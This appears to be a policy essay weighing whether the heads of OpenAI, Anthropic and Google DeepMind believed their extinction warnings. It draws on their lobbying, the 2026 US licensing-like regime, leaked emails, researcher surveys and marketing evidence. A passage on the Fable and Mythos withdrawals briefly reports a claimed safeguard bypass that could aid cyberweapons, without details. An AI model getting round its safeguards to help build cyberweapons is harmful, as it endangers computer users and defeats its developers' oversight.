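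Legislators accepted many of the changes. On August 21 Amodei wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain. More than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies, including people from all three labs, urged Newsom to sign. He vetoed the bill in September, partly because it applied only to the largest models, whether or not people used them for anything risky.

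Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which required less. Large developers have to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. The state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation. The strictest duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum fine is less than 0.2% of their revenue.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it, which suggests it wasn't simply resisting regulation as companies often do. The law's exemption for smaller companies also suggests that Anthropic wasn't trying to shut them out. But supporting the law required little sacrifice. Anthropic already published a safety plan, and it argued that the law would stop competitors from gaining an advantage by disclosing less.

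OpenAI did not endorse SB 53. It asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. That would have spared companies some duplicate paperwork, but it might have left California with little to enforce. Google did not endorse the bill either, and Chamber of Progress, a trade group that Google helps fund, lobbied against it.

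### Altman's second hearing

Altman testified to the Senate again on May 8, 2025, this time before the Commerce Committee. Its chairman, Ted Cruz, asked how harmful it would be if America followed Europe and created a "heavy-handed" process in which the government had to approve AI in advance. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman said.

Two years earlier, Altman had wanted an agency that could license powerful models and revoke those licences. Cruz's question was loaded, and Altman could have opposed heavy-handed licensing for everything while still favouring a narrow licence for a few dangerous models. He did not make that distinction, although he had made it carefully in 2023. He also told the senators he would prefer one light federal framework to fifty sets of state rules.

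By then OpenAI's written proposals also asked for less regulation. In March 2025 it had proposed that AI companies work with the federal government voluntarily and receive relief from state laws in return. Google also wanted federal law to override state rules on leading models. OpenAI's proposal weakens Kwon's argument against SB 1047, because OpenAI had preferred federal rules to California's, and the federal rules it later proposed were largely voluntary.

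Anthropic opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, the most ambitious attempt to override the states. Amodei called it "far too blunt" in *The New York Times* in June 2025, and the Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1. In December President Trump issued an executive order that, according to the law firm DWT (2025), aimed to override or penalise state rules he considered burdensome. DWT expected the states to challenge the order.

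### Money for elections

People at OpenAI and Anthropic have also spent money on opposite sides of the debate over AI regulation. In August 2025 a group of investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million in commitments. The venture capital firm a16z is a donor, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million that year. The fund supports a single national policy and opposes what it sees as a patchwork of state laws.

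Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state bill that required the largest AI developers to write safety plans and, like SB 1047, did not apply to small companies. If Brockman had wanted to use regulation against small competitors, he would have had no reason to pay for this campaign, and a16z, which invests in such competitors, would have been an odd partner.

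In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want safeguards on AI. Like nearly all political donations, this was a way to buy influence, but it supported people who promised to regulate Anthropic.

Anthropic donated company money, but Brockman donated his own, so his donation is weaker evidence of what OpenAI wanted. However, he and Altman had both signed the May 2023 proposal for international inspections.

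### Licensing without a licensing law

The federal government finally acted in June 2026, in a way that none of the labs had proposed. President Trump's executive order of June 2, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Their developers could then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Nothing in that section of the order authorised "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

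Amodei thought voluntary arrangements were no longer enough. On June 10 he published *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), an essay in which he described political institutions as slow to act. He wanted outside experts to test powerful models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the government to be able to block any model that failed. In *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Axios described Anthropic's ideas as far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, and correctly predicted that people would accuse the company of protecting its own dominance.

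Two days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone. The department appeared to be using its power over exports, which it had never before used to control access to an AI model.

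The two sides disagreed about why. David Sacks said a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused. Anthropic replied that the tester had found only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

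If Sacks was right, Anthropic had refused to do what its chief executive had just said governments should be able to demand. But Amodei had also asked for outside assessments and for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over another attempt to restrict its business, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies. Anthropic could consistently support government powers to restrict models and still object to their use against it alone.

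The government lifted the controls on June 30. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the government's approach "volatile" and said it undermined efforts to govern AI internationally. By then OpenAI had received its own request from the government. On June 26 it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and gave the government the list. Altman called this "bad news" and said he had planned to open the model to everyone. The administration approved a broad release in July.

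In early August officials reportedly completed the voluntary framework but did not publish it. Adam Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an analysis for the legal site Lawfare, called the result a de facto licensing system. Outsiders had to guess which models the framework covered and who was allowed to see it. Conner had made the argument at more length in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, for the Center for American Progress. He argued that no single step created a licence, but that a company that had watched Anthropic lose two products would hardly feel free to refuse a request. He wanted Congress to set clear procedures and let companies challenge restrictions in court.

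Conner works for a left-leaning think tank, but people on the right reached much the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime", and AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* described "an ad hoc licensing regime".

They are right that companies now need something like permission, but the system lacks much of what makes a licence useful. Altman's 2023 proposal included known safety standards and independent auditors to judge whether a model met them. Under the 2026 system, a developer may not know what standard its model must meet, and the public can't check whether an approved model is safe.

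On September 29 the White House added a voluntary agreement. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page accord, which Trump called "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). They agreed to "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Basu described this as self-regulation, though the accord left room for future "laws or regulations". Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Amodei signed but called it only "a start".

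### Who pays and who benefits

So far the American system has mostly hurt the leading companies, which critics in 2023 had expected licensing to protect. Anthropic lost its best products for more than two weeks, and OpenAI had to postpone a launch. Customers that had built their software on Fable 5 had to find another model over a weekend. War on the Rocks warned that every unpredictable pause could push companies and governments towards Chinese models, which were cheaper and nearly as good.

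The system could still favour large companies later, because waiting for approval would hurt them less. The order's threshold depends on what a model can do, not what it cost, so as training gets cheaper, a small company or an open-source group could have to deal with the National Security Agency.

Secrecy gives a different advantage to companies on good terms with the government, because officials can choose which partners see a model early and which companies have to wait. No lab keeps that advantage for long, since the next administration may favour others. Even companies that dislike regulation may therefore prefer published rules. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that some people in the industry, which had bet heavily on Trump, now yearned for the kind of regulation President Biden had favoured.

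The September accord costs its signatories little beyond paying evaluators and auditors. It places no burden on smaller companies, so it does nothing to shut out rivals. It may protect the signatories from stricter laws if legislators decide the problem has been dealt with.

### How each lab scores

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google and Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal rules, 2023 | For licences on future models | For compulsory outside testing and registration of large training runs | Against a new AI regulator |
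| SB 1047, 2024 | Against | Sought a weaker bill, then cautiously favourable | Against |
| SB 53, 2025 | No endorsement; wanted other agreements to count instead | For | No endorsement |
| State laws, 2025 | Wanted federal relief from them | Against a ten-year ban on them | Wanted federal law to override them |
| Blocking unsafe models | Altman called European-style approval "disastrous" in 2025 | For, from June 2026 | Hassabis proposed voluntary reviews in 2026 that might become compulsory |

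OpenAI's record looks most like ordinary resistance to regulation. It supported licences while Congress was discussing them, then opposed or tried to soften the actual bills. The record doesn't fit well with the theory that it wanted to shut out rivals, because OpenAI fought SB 1047, which would have burdened its largest competitors but not small ones. Its 2023 proposals are still some evidence of sincere concern, since they were detailed and would have been costly. Altman also softened his public warnings over the same period, so his views may have changed along with his lobbying. In July 2026 he proposed an international body to certify AI companies, which is closer to what he asked for in 2023, but nobody has yet turned it into a bill that OpenAI would have to support or oppose.

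Anthropic's lobbying comes closest to what we would expect from a company worried about AI. It backed a bill that passed, funded candidates who wanted more regulation, and kept asking for the government to have the power to block models even after the government had blocked two of its own. The strongest evidence against it is that it helped weaken SB 1047 and that the law it most clearly supported placed little burden on it. Its plan to require approval before release could also help it against smaller competitors, so the suspicion that it wants to shut them out has some basis, though the case is weaker than Sacks claimed.

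Google's record also fits ordinary resistance to regulation, but its lobbying was closer to its words than OpenAI's because it never asked for licences. Its lobbying did conflict with Hassabis's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, since Google opposed a regulator that might have worked on that risk. But Hassabis ran a laboratory inside a much larger company, so Google's lobbying is weaker evidence of his beliefs than OpenAI's is of Altman's.

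## Did the lab leaders believe their own warnings?

Lobbying shows what a company wanted from legislators, which may differ from what its chief executive believes. An executive may oppose a bill despite fearing extinction because he thinks the bill wouldn't prevent it, or support one only because it would hurt a competitor.

The lab leaders' signatures on the extinction statement are weak evidence of what they believed. Suppose, for illustration, that a leader who sincerely feared extinction had an 80% chance of signing, and that a leader who was only calculating his own advantage had a 60% chance, perhaps because his rivals were signing. The signature would then raise the odds of sincerity by only a third (0.8/0.6 ≈ 1.33), so someone who began with even odds should end up 57% confident that the leader meant it. Later public warnings add even less, because a calculating leader who had signed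 would want to sound consistent.

A private letter could be much stronger evidence. If a sincere leader would mention his fear in one with a probability of 0.4, and a calculating leader with a probability of 0.04, then a letter mentioning it multiplies the odds that he is sincere by ten, which raises a 50% probability to 91%. A warning is also better evidence if it goes against the speaker's interests, or if he gave it before he had anything to sell.

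In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) called it "clearly false" that the companies were warning about AI to promote their products, distract people from present harms or shut out rivals. He argued that experts with no ties to the companies were just as worried, that the leaders had given the same warnings before they had companies, and that such plots would be "incredibly dumb".

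### Before they had anything to sell

The best early evidence is about Amodei. A 62-page transcript records a discussion of strategy he had on October 27, 2013, with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others who were worried about superintelligence. OpenAI did not exist yet, and according to Alexander, Amodei was not yet working in technology.

By July 2017 Amodei was an employee at OpenAI. He told the podcast *80,000 Hours* that its safety team consisted of himself and Paul Christiano, with a third person about to join. He feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety, and hoped they could co-operate. The same year, according to a *New Yorker* article that Alexander quotes, he hired a former public-interest lawyer, Page Hedley, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley suggested a coalition of labs that might eventually work with an international body like NATO. Amodei's 2026 proposals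 for pacing AI development are similar.

Amodei's company, Anthropic, also passed up an early chatbot release for safety. It wrote in March 2023 that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI then launched ChatGPT and became the best-known name in AI. A company that only wanted to profit from fear would probably have released its chatbot first.

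The best evidence that Altman believed his warnings is the blog post that Senator Blumenthal quoted to him. Altman published it in February 2015, about ten months before OpenAI's founding, when he ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. In *Machine intelligence, part 1* he asked how people could survive superhuman machines and answered, "It may not be possible." He recommended Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and said it was "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to believe such machines would be very dangerous but assume they were far off. In a second part he called for government regulation, and he thanked Amodei especially for reading drafts.

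Altman was more flippant that June, in an interview at an Airbnb conference. Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’*, quotes him saying AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but there would be "great companies" in the meantime. He also said that if he were President Obama, he might commit $100 billion to AI safety research. The remark about great companies was at least partly a joke, but it suggests that he never saw the danger as a reason to stay out of the business.

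There is less early evidence for Hassabis. Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with him and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010, told an interviewer in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the founders got Google to promise an ethics board as part of the deal. This shows that people at the top of DeepMind took the danger seriously before it had a chatbot to promote, but we can't assume Hassabis shared Legg's views.

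The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the destruction of humanity by AI a story that the AI industry imposed. The industry has spread the story but did not invent it. In 1951, when only a handful of electronic computers existed, Alan Turing suggested that people should expect machines to take control at some stage.

### The emails in Musk's lawsuit

Musk helped found OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and sued the company and Altman in 2024, alleging that they had abandoned its non-profit mission. The dispute made many of the founders' private emails public.

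In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI. He therefore thought it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first, and suggested "a Manhattan Project for AI". The following month he sent Musk a plan for a laboratory in which safety would be "a first-class requirement".

Although these emails are private and predate the company, they are imperfect evidence of what Altman believed, because he was seeking support from Musk, who was very rich and already famous for fearing AI. A calculating founder would have sent much the same message. In his complaint, Musk accuses Altman of preying on his concern about AI's existential dangers. The February blog post is better evidence, even though it was public, because Altman wrote it before he proposed the project to Musk.

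In January 2016, Ilya Sutskever wrote an email about an article that warned against making AI research open to everyone. He took seriously the worry that publishing everything might help an unscrupulous group build an unsafe system, and he argued that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. But he thought sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being, partly "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied, "Yup."

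In private, the founders were therefore treating the danger as a practical problem. They also knew that a high-minded public position could help them hire people. The email is evidence that they were both sincere and strategic.

Greg Brockman seems to have been more interested in winning. Hedley told the *New Yorker* that when he presented his plan for a coalition of labs, Brockman kept returning to how OpenAI could raise more money and beat its competitors. Hedley was recalling a conversation from about nine years earlier, and his account may be unfair. But in private notes from 2017, which also came out in the lawsuit, Brockman asked what would take him to $1 billion. Six years later he co-wrote OpenAI's proposal for international inspections of superintelligence. His desire to be rich makes his public warnings harder to interpret, though he could also have feared extinction.

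### Altman's change of tone

In July 2023, five weeks after the extinction statement, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI much more capable than themselves. Sutskever led it with another researcher, Jan Leike, and OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Computing power was scarce and OpenAI could have used it to improve its products, so the promise looked like evidence that the company was really worried.

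OpenAI dissolved the team after less than a year, when Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Fortune* reported that the team had never received the promised share of computing power. OpenAI's failure to keep that promise is evidence against its sincerity, if the promise was evidence for it.

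Altman had also begun to sound less alarmed. In 2015 he had compared humanity's position relative to AI to that of bacteria on a person's hands. In an interview shortly before the board ousted him in November 2023, he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct", and that he expected the future to be great. His September 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age" did not mention extinction, and the only specific disadvantage it discussed was job disruption. When a Fox News interviewer asked him what would happen if the tool decided to take over, he answered that "tools in many senses are already smarter than we are", and gave the internet as an example.

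He may have changed his mind. In his 2015 post, he worried about programs that pursue a narrow goal in unexpected ways, and ChatGPT was fairly good at understanding what people want. A reasonable person could have become less afraid after using it. His signing the extinction statement is also consistent with thinking that extinction is unlikely.

A less flattering explanation is that Altman said whatever suited OpenAI at the time. In 2015, fear of AI helped to attract Musk and idealistic researchers. In May 2023, it made Altman welcome in the Senate. By late 2024, he was raising billions of dollars and had less use for it. That last change fits poorly with some critics' claim that the warnings were meant to impress investors, since OpenAI announced a $6.6 billion investment in October 2024, the month after Altman published an essay that did not mention extinction.

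Neither explanation requires Altman to have been lying in 2015. A founder can sincerely fear something, find that talking about it brings opportunities, and keep talking about it after the fear has faded. Alexander's early evidence can't rule this out, because it shows what someone believed at the time but not why he spoke later. Altman probably believed in the danger in 2015 and still believed in it to some extent in 2023, but he also seems to have let OpenAI's needs affect how much he said about it.

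Amodei's tone also changed, though less consistently in one direction. In October 2024 he published a 14,000-word essay about the good that AI could do, partly because he had become known for predicting doom. By 2026, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, he was warning about AI more urgently than ever. This is some evidence that he was not just adjusting his message to please investors, although it would be weaker evidence if investors find such warnings appealing.

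### People who gave something up

Jacob Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text. His job was to make models more capable, so he did not have a safety team member's professional reason to emphasise danger. According to Alexander, he probably gave up millions of dollars in shares when he resigned in September 2026.

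In a post collected in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon wrote about his former bosses. He said that many executives and senior researchers phrased their views cautiously in the press "to sound sensible", but that he had heard the same people express fear in private. If the warnings had been advertising, we would expect executives to sound more frightened in public than in private. This is only one man's account of conversations that outsiders can't check. But Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, agreed that many researchers there believed they were building something that could kill everyone, and Anna Wang, who had moved from DeepMind to Anthropic, called this belief "a common sentiment amongst my peers".

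Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, wrote that he would burn his shares for a one per cent better chance of surviving. Zeteo asked whether he and his colleagues would do so once Anthropic's shares were worth billions. That is a fair question, because people can offer to give up money on condition that it saves the world without actually giving any up.

Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing about $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI later dropped the requirement, but he couldn't have counted on that. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, which went on to test GPT-4. After Coxon's resignation, Christiano said he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction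 warning*).

The employees who resigned and warned the public almost certainly mean what they say. Their warnings are better evidence that fear exists inside the labs than of how common it is, because employees who aren't worried are unlikely to resign and say so. The warnings are also only indirect evidence of what Altman, Amodei and Hassabis believe. A leader who works every day with people who are afraid may come to share their fear, or may learn what to say to keep them from leaving.

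### Researchers outside the labs

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are among the best-known scientists who share the labs' concern. Hinton has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10% to 50%, and Bengio, a professor in Montreal, turned much of his attention to the danger in 2023. Alexander contrasts them with Yann LeCun, who now runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried. But LeCun was dismissing the danger long before he founded it. If early statements count as evidence that Amodei is sincere, they should count for LeCun too.

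Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on safety at OpenAI and DeepMind, wrote in October 2026 that there was about a 50% chance "we all die" because of AI smarter than humans (Irving 2026, in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*). Famous scientists may be unusual, so Alexander also relied on a survey.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues surveyed 1,580 AI researchers in 2024, most of them academics. Over half saw at least a 10% risk that AI would lead to human extinction or to a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, and 72% wanted AI safety research to have higher priority. Because the question covered disempowerment as well as extinction, someone who expected humans to live comfortably but never again make an important decision could have given a high number.

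The figure of half of researchers giving at least 10% is slightly above the earlier results. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that between 38% and 51% did so in 2023, depending on how the question was worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a 2023 median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, from 1,321 answers to the question worded most like Alexander's. A minority of very high answers raised the mean.

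The usual objection to these surveys is that worried researchers are more likely to answer. In 2023, the organisers wrote to everyone they could find who had published in six leading conferences and journals. They received 2,778 replies from 18,459 working addresses, a response rate of 15% (AI Impacts), which is low but normal for a large survey of specialists. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", the organisers paid people to take part, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes the other years' surveys as very similar.

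Even a strong response bias would leave a substantial share of researchers worried. If people who saw at least a 10% risk were three times as likely to answer as everyone else and made up half of the replies, they would still be a quarter of the researchers contacted. Self-selection can be much stronger than that, though. When the organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked their audience a similar question beforehand, the median answer was around 50%, ten times the researchers' median.

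Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported another complaint, that the survey's framing promotes the idea of extinction. This is a good reason not to treat 5% or 10% as a measurement of the danger, and AI Impacts agrees that the numbers are rough guesses, not reliable forecasts. But the numbers are good evidence that people with nothing to sell also worry about extinction.

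This evidence doesn't show that the lab leaders were sincere. In Marc Andreessen's comparison, bootleggers gain from the Baptists' campaign because the Baptists mean it, and an executive could likewise repeat Hinton's warning without believing it. The survey modestly supports the view that they were sincere. If a large minority of academics hold a belief, it is not surprising that people who run AI labs hold it too, so we need less evidence to accept that they do.

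### Would the plot have made sense?

Alexander also thought a company would be foolish to promote itself by talking about extinction. The journalist Garrison Lovely had already tested a similar idea in December 2024 by collecting what the heads of the largest technology companies had said on the subject. Most had played the danger down or avoided the question, which would be surprising if such talk were good for business. Apple's Tim Cook, for example, was asked about extinction on television in June 2023 and called for regulation without answering. Elon Musk was the only current head of a very large technology company who called AI an existential risk.

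Lovely also recounted an episode from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*. In 2014 Mark Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting and tried to persuade him to tone down his warnings about AI. According to Metz, Zuckerberg didn't want legislators to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world by moving into AI. So at least one powerful executive privately thought that talk of doom would lead to trouble with the government rather than favourable laws.

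Lovely's evidence is strong against a plot by the whole industry, but weaker against one by the three labs. Facebook already had a profitable business to protect in 2014. A new lab with no products needed donors and researchers, and some researchers wanted to work somewhere that took the danger seriously. So the same warning could have hurt Facebook and helped OpenAI.

If the warnings were a strategy, it may also look foolish only in retrospect. When the labs' leaders signed the extinction statement, no government was close to restricting their models, so there was little risk that one would act on the warnings. That risk was much larger by June 2026, when the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models. Amodei kept giving the warnings after that, which anyone who suspects they were a trick would have to explain.

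Some of those who accuse the labs of trickery also have an interest at stake. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argued that industry insiders and political groups wanted AI left unregulated, and so were promoting the idea that concern about it was a "psyop". An interest in making a claim doesn't make it false, and that applies to the labs' warnings as well as to the accusations against them.

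### Belief, gain and truth

Whether a leader believed the warning, whether he gained from it and whether it was true are separate questions. Amodei could have believed his warning, been right and profited from giving it. A cynic could also give a true warning just to make money, as an arms dealer might when he tells a government that its neighbour is buying missiles.

Altman told the Senate in 2023 that he owned no shares in OpenAI, so he had little direct financial reason to exaggerate. But the warnings also made presidents and prime ministers want to meet him, and a person can enjoy that without having planned it. Outsiders often cannot tell such motives apart, and the person who has them may not be able to either.

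Continuing to build AI is some evidence that a leader didn't believe his own warnings, but not much. Many people think a sincere leader would have stopped, and Vitalik Buterin described it as natural to wonder whether people who believe in the danger and carry on at full speed are "some kind of death cult". But a leader who thinks his rivals would be more reckless can believe the warning and keep building. He may be deceiving himself about the rivals, and so be mistaken about his own importance, while being entirely honest about his fear.

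Sincerity is only weak evidence that the danger is real. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, accepted that the insiders who spoke out in September believed what they said, but argued that this was no reason for anyone else to believe them. He pointed out that nearly everyone in AI safety also belongs to the Rationalists, a community with roots in the Bay Area and on internet forums such as LessWrong. Agreement among people who learned to fear superintelligence from the same essays and friends is much weaker evidence than agreement among people who reached that conclusion separately.

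Karpf's explanation fits the labs' safety staff better than it fits the field as a whole. In the 2023 survey, AI Impacts looked separately at researchers who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of machines smarter than people. These researchers were unlikely to have spent years on Rationalist forums, but their median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster was also 5%.

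## Did the warnings sell products or draw attention from present harms?

Whether the warnings sold products or drew attention from present harms is a separate question from whether the lab leaders believed them. Even a sincere warning about extinction can lead a legislature to drop biased hiring software from its agenda, and a warning meant to sell subscriptions may not sell any. Researchers have tested the claim about distraction much more carefully than the claim about sales.

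### What readers worry about

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) described three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines about AI. Some presented it as a catastrophic threat, others covered present problems such as discrimination and misinformation, and others described its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a convenient result afterwards.

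People who read the catastrophic headlines became more worried about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms such as bias and job losses, which still worried them much more. This is evidence against the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from such harms. Hoes concluded in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

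This is good evidence against the idea that ordinary readers can only worry about one kind of AI risk at a time. The experiments averaged 3,600 people each, so a large distraction effect would probably have shown up. But reading headlines in an online survey is very different from hearing about extinction for months.

The experiments also don't show what happened in newsrooms and legislatures, where attention is limited. If a committee devotes four of its ten hearings on AI in a year to superintelligence, six are left for everything else, even if every member is as worried about bias as before. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, likewise treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who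 argue that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented harms less visible.

Some campaigners think extinction is a poor subject for holding the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argued that messages about extinction had "not produced sustained mobilization". They suggested that people avoid thinking about death, find exponential growth hard to imagine, and can't connect the danger to their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and reported that concern rose when the subject was closer to daily life, such as jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, the warnings can't have taken up much of the public's attention. The warnings might still have influenced a few hundred legislators and officials, who matter more to the distraction charge.

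### What legislators did

*Big bang, low bar* recounts that the risk of extinction from AI came up in the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament in 2023, before Britain held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November. The editors of *Nature* objected that talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday" was hindering action on actual risks.

But governments did not drop present harms. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, five months after the extinction statement, required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. It also dealt with privacy, the treatment of workers, and discrimination by landlords and benefit programmes. The EU's AI Act kept its strict rules for systems that rank job applicants and added duties for makers of powerful models. In May 2025 the United States made it a crime to publish sexual images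 of people without their consent, including images made with AI.

A House of Lords committee, discussed in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, thought apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. It listed cyberattacks, child sexual exploitation material, terrorist content and disinformation among the near-term security risks, but accepted that catastrophe, though less likely, could not be ruled out.

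Some evidence supports the critics. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That November the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's high-risk rules, which cover uses such as hiring, until as late as December 2027. The duties for makers of general-purpose models had already taken effect. In both cases, officials put off or gave up work on bias while work on the most powerful models continued, roughly as the critics had feared.

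However, fear of extinction does not seem to have been the main reason for either decision. The British institute took on more work on crime, including child abuse images, which are also a present harm. The Commission wanted to help European businesses, and the technical standards they needed to comply were not ready.

A better test than these examples would be to compare the number of bills, hearings and articles on each kind of harm before and after May 2023. The result would still be hard to interpret, because ChatGPT had become popular only a few months earlier and interest in every kind of AI risk was growing. The warnings may have delayed action on present harms, but the evidence for that is weak.

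### Did fear sell anything?

No experiments on sales compare to those on readers, and both sides rely on anecdotes. Researchers could test the effect directly by offering the same AI model to two groups of managers, telling only one group that its maker fears it may help to end the world, and seeing which group pays more.

AI companies don't seem to rely on fear in their paid advertising. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes of empowerment and efficiency. One company suggested that AI could organise a book club. These findings are compatible with his view that talk of doom is also part of the sales pitch, because he thinks frightening interviews and resignation posts complement the commercials.

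AI companies do use safety as a selling point. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reported that Anthropic attracts business customers by emphasising how seriously it takes safety. A bank that wants a chatbot to handle its customers' records may well prefer a supplier known for its concern about risk, and a carmaker that advertises its airbags similarly benefits from the public's knowledge that crashes kill. The State of AI, a news site, argued that existential risk had been "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss" because it set the company apart from its rivals. That is plausible, but it is an argument about how buyers might think, and the site gave no figures on what they bought.

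The available figures suggest that customers care more about whether the product is good than about the warnings. In the summer of 2026 the warnings were louder than ever, with the employees' letter in July and Amodei's first essay on pacing AI in September. Yet Anthropic's growth slowed that quarter, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), though revenue still rose 45% in three months, to $16.8 billion. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had struggled because people disliked several of its recent models and OpenAI's Astra was impressive.

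Sutskever's 2016 email about openness and Amodei's account of why people join Anthropic both suggest that a company's stated principles help it recruit, but we can't tell from them how many recruits would have joined anyway.

The drawbacks for the companies are better documented, though it is hard to separate the effects of warning about AI from those of building it. After the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, the cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that investors should have expected it. In his view, a company that spends trillions on something powerful enough to scare people will attract the government's interest. He also thought this kind of intervention would discourage research at other companies, including OpenAI.

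Anthropic's caution had already lost it government customers. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that President Trump told federal agencies in February to stop using the company's technology, after it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic told investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or forgo purchases. Because the dispute was about two particular uses and not about extinction, it shows only that a reputation for caution can lose a company business.

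### Claude Mythos and "fear-based marketing"

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release to everyone. It said the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Attackers could use such flaws to break into computers, so Anthropic gave the model to about fifty organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and Google, to let them repair their software first. It offered them up to $100 million worth of free use.

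On a podcast later that month, Altman called this "fear-based marketing" and compared it to telling people you have built a bomb and will sell them a shelter. He also suspected that some people wanted to keep AI in the hands of a small group.

Three years earlier, Brian Merchant and other critics had said much the same about Altman. OpenAI had also initially withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early predecessor of ChatGPT, in 2019 because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. This history put Altman in a good position to know how such an announcement sounds to people outside the company, though it doesn't make him wrong about Mythos.

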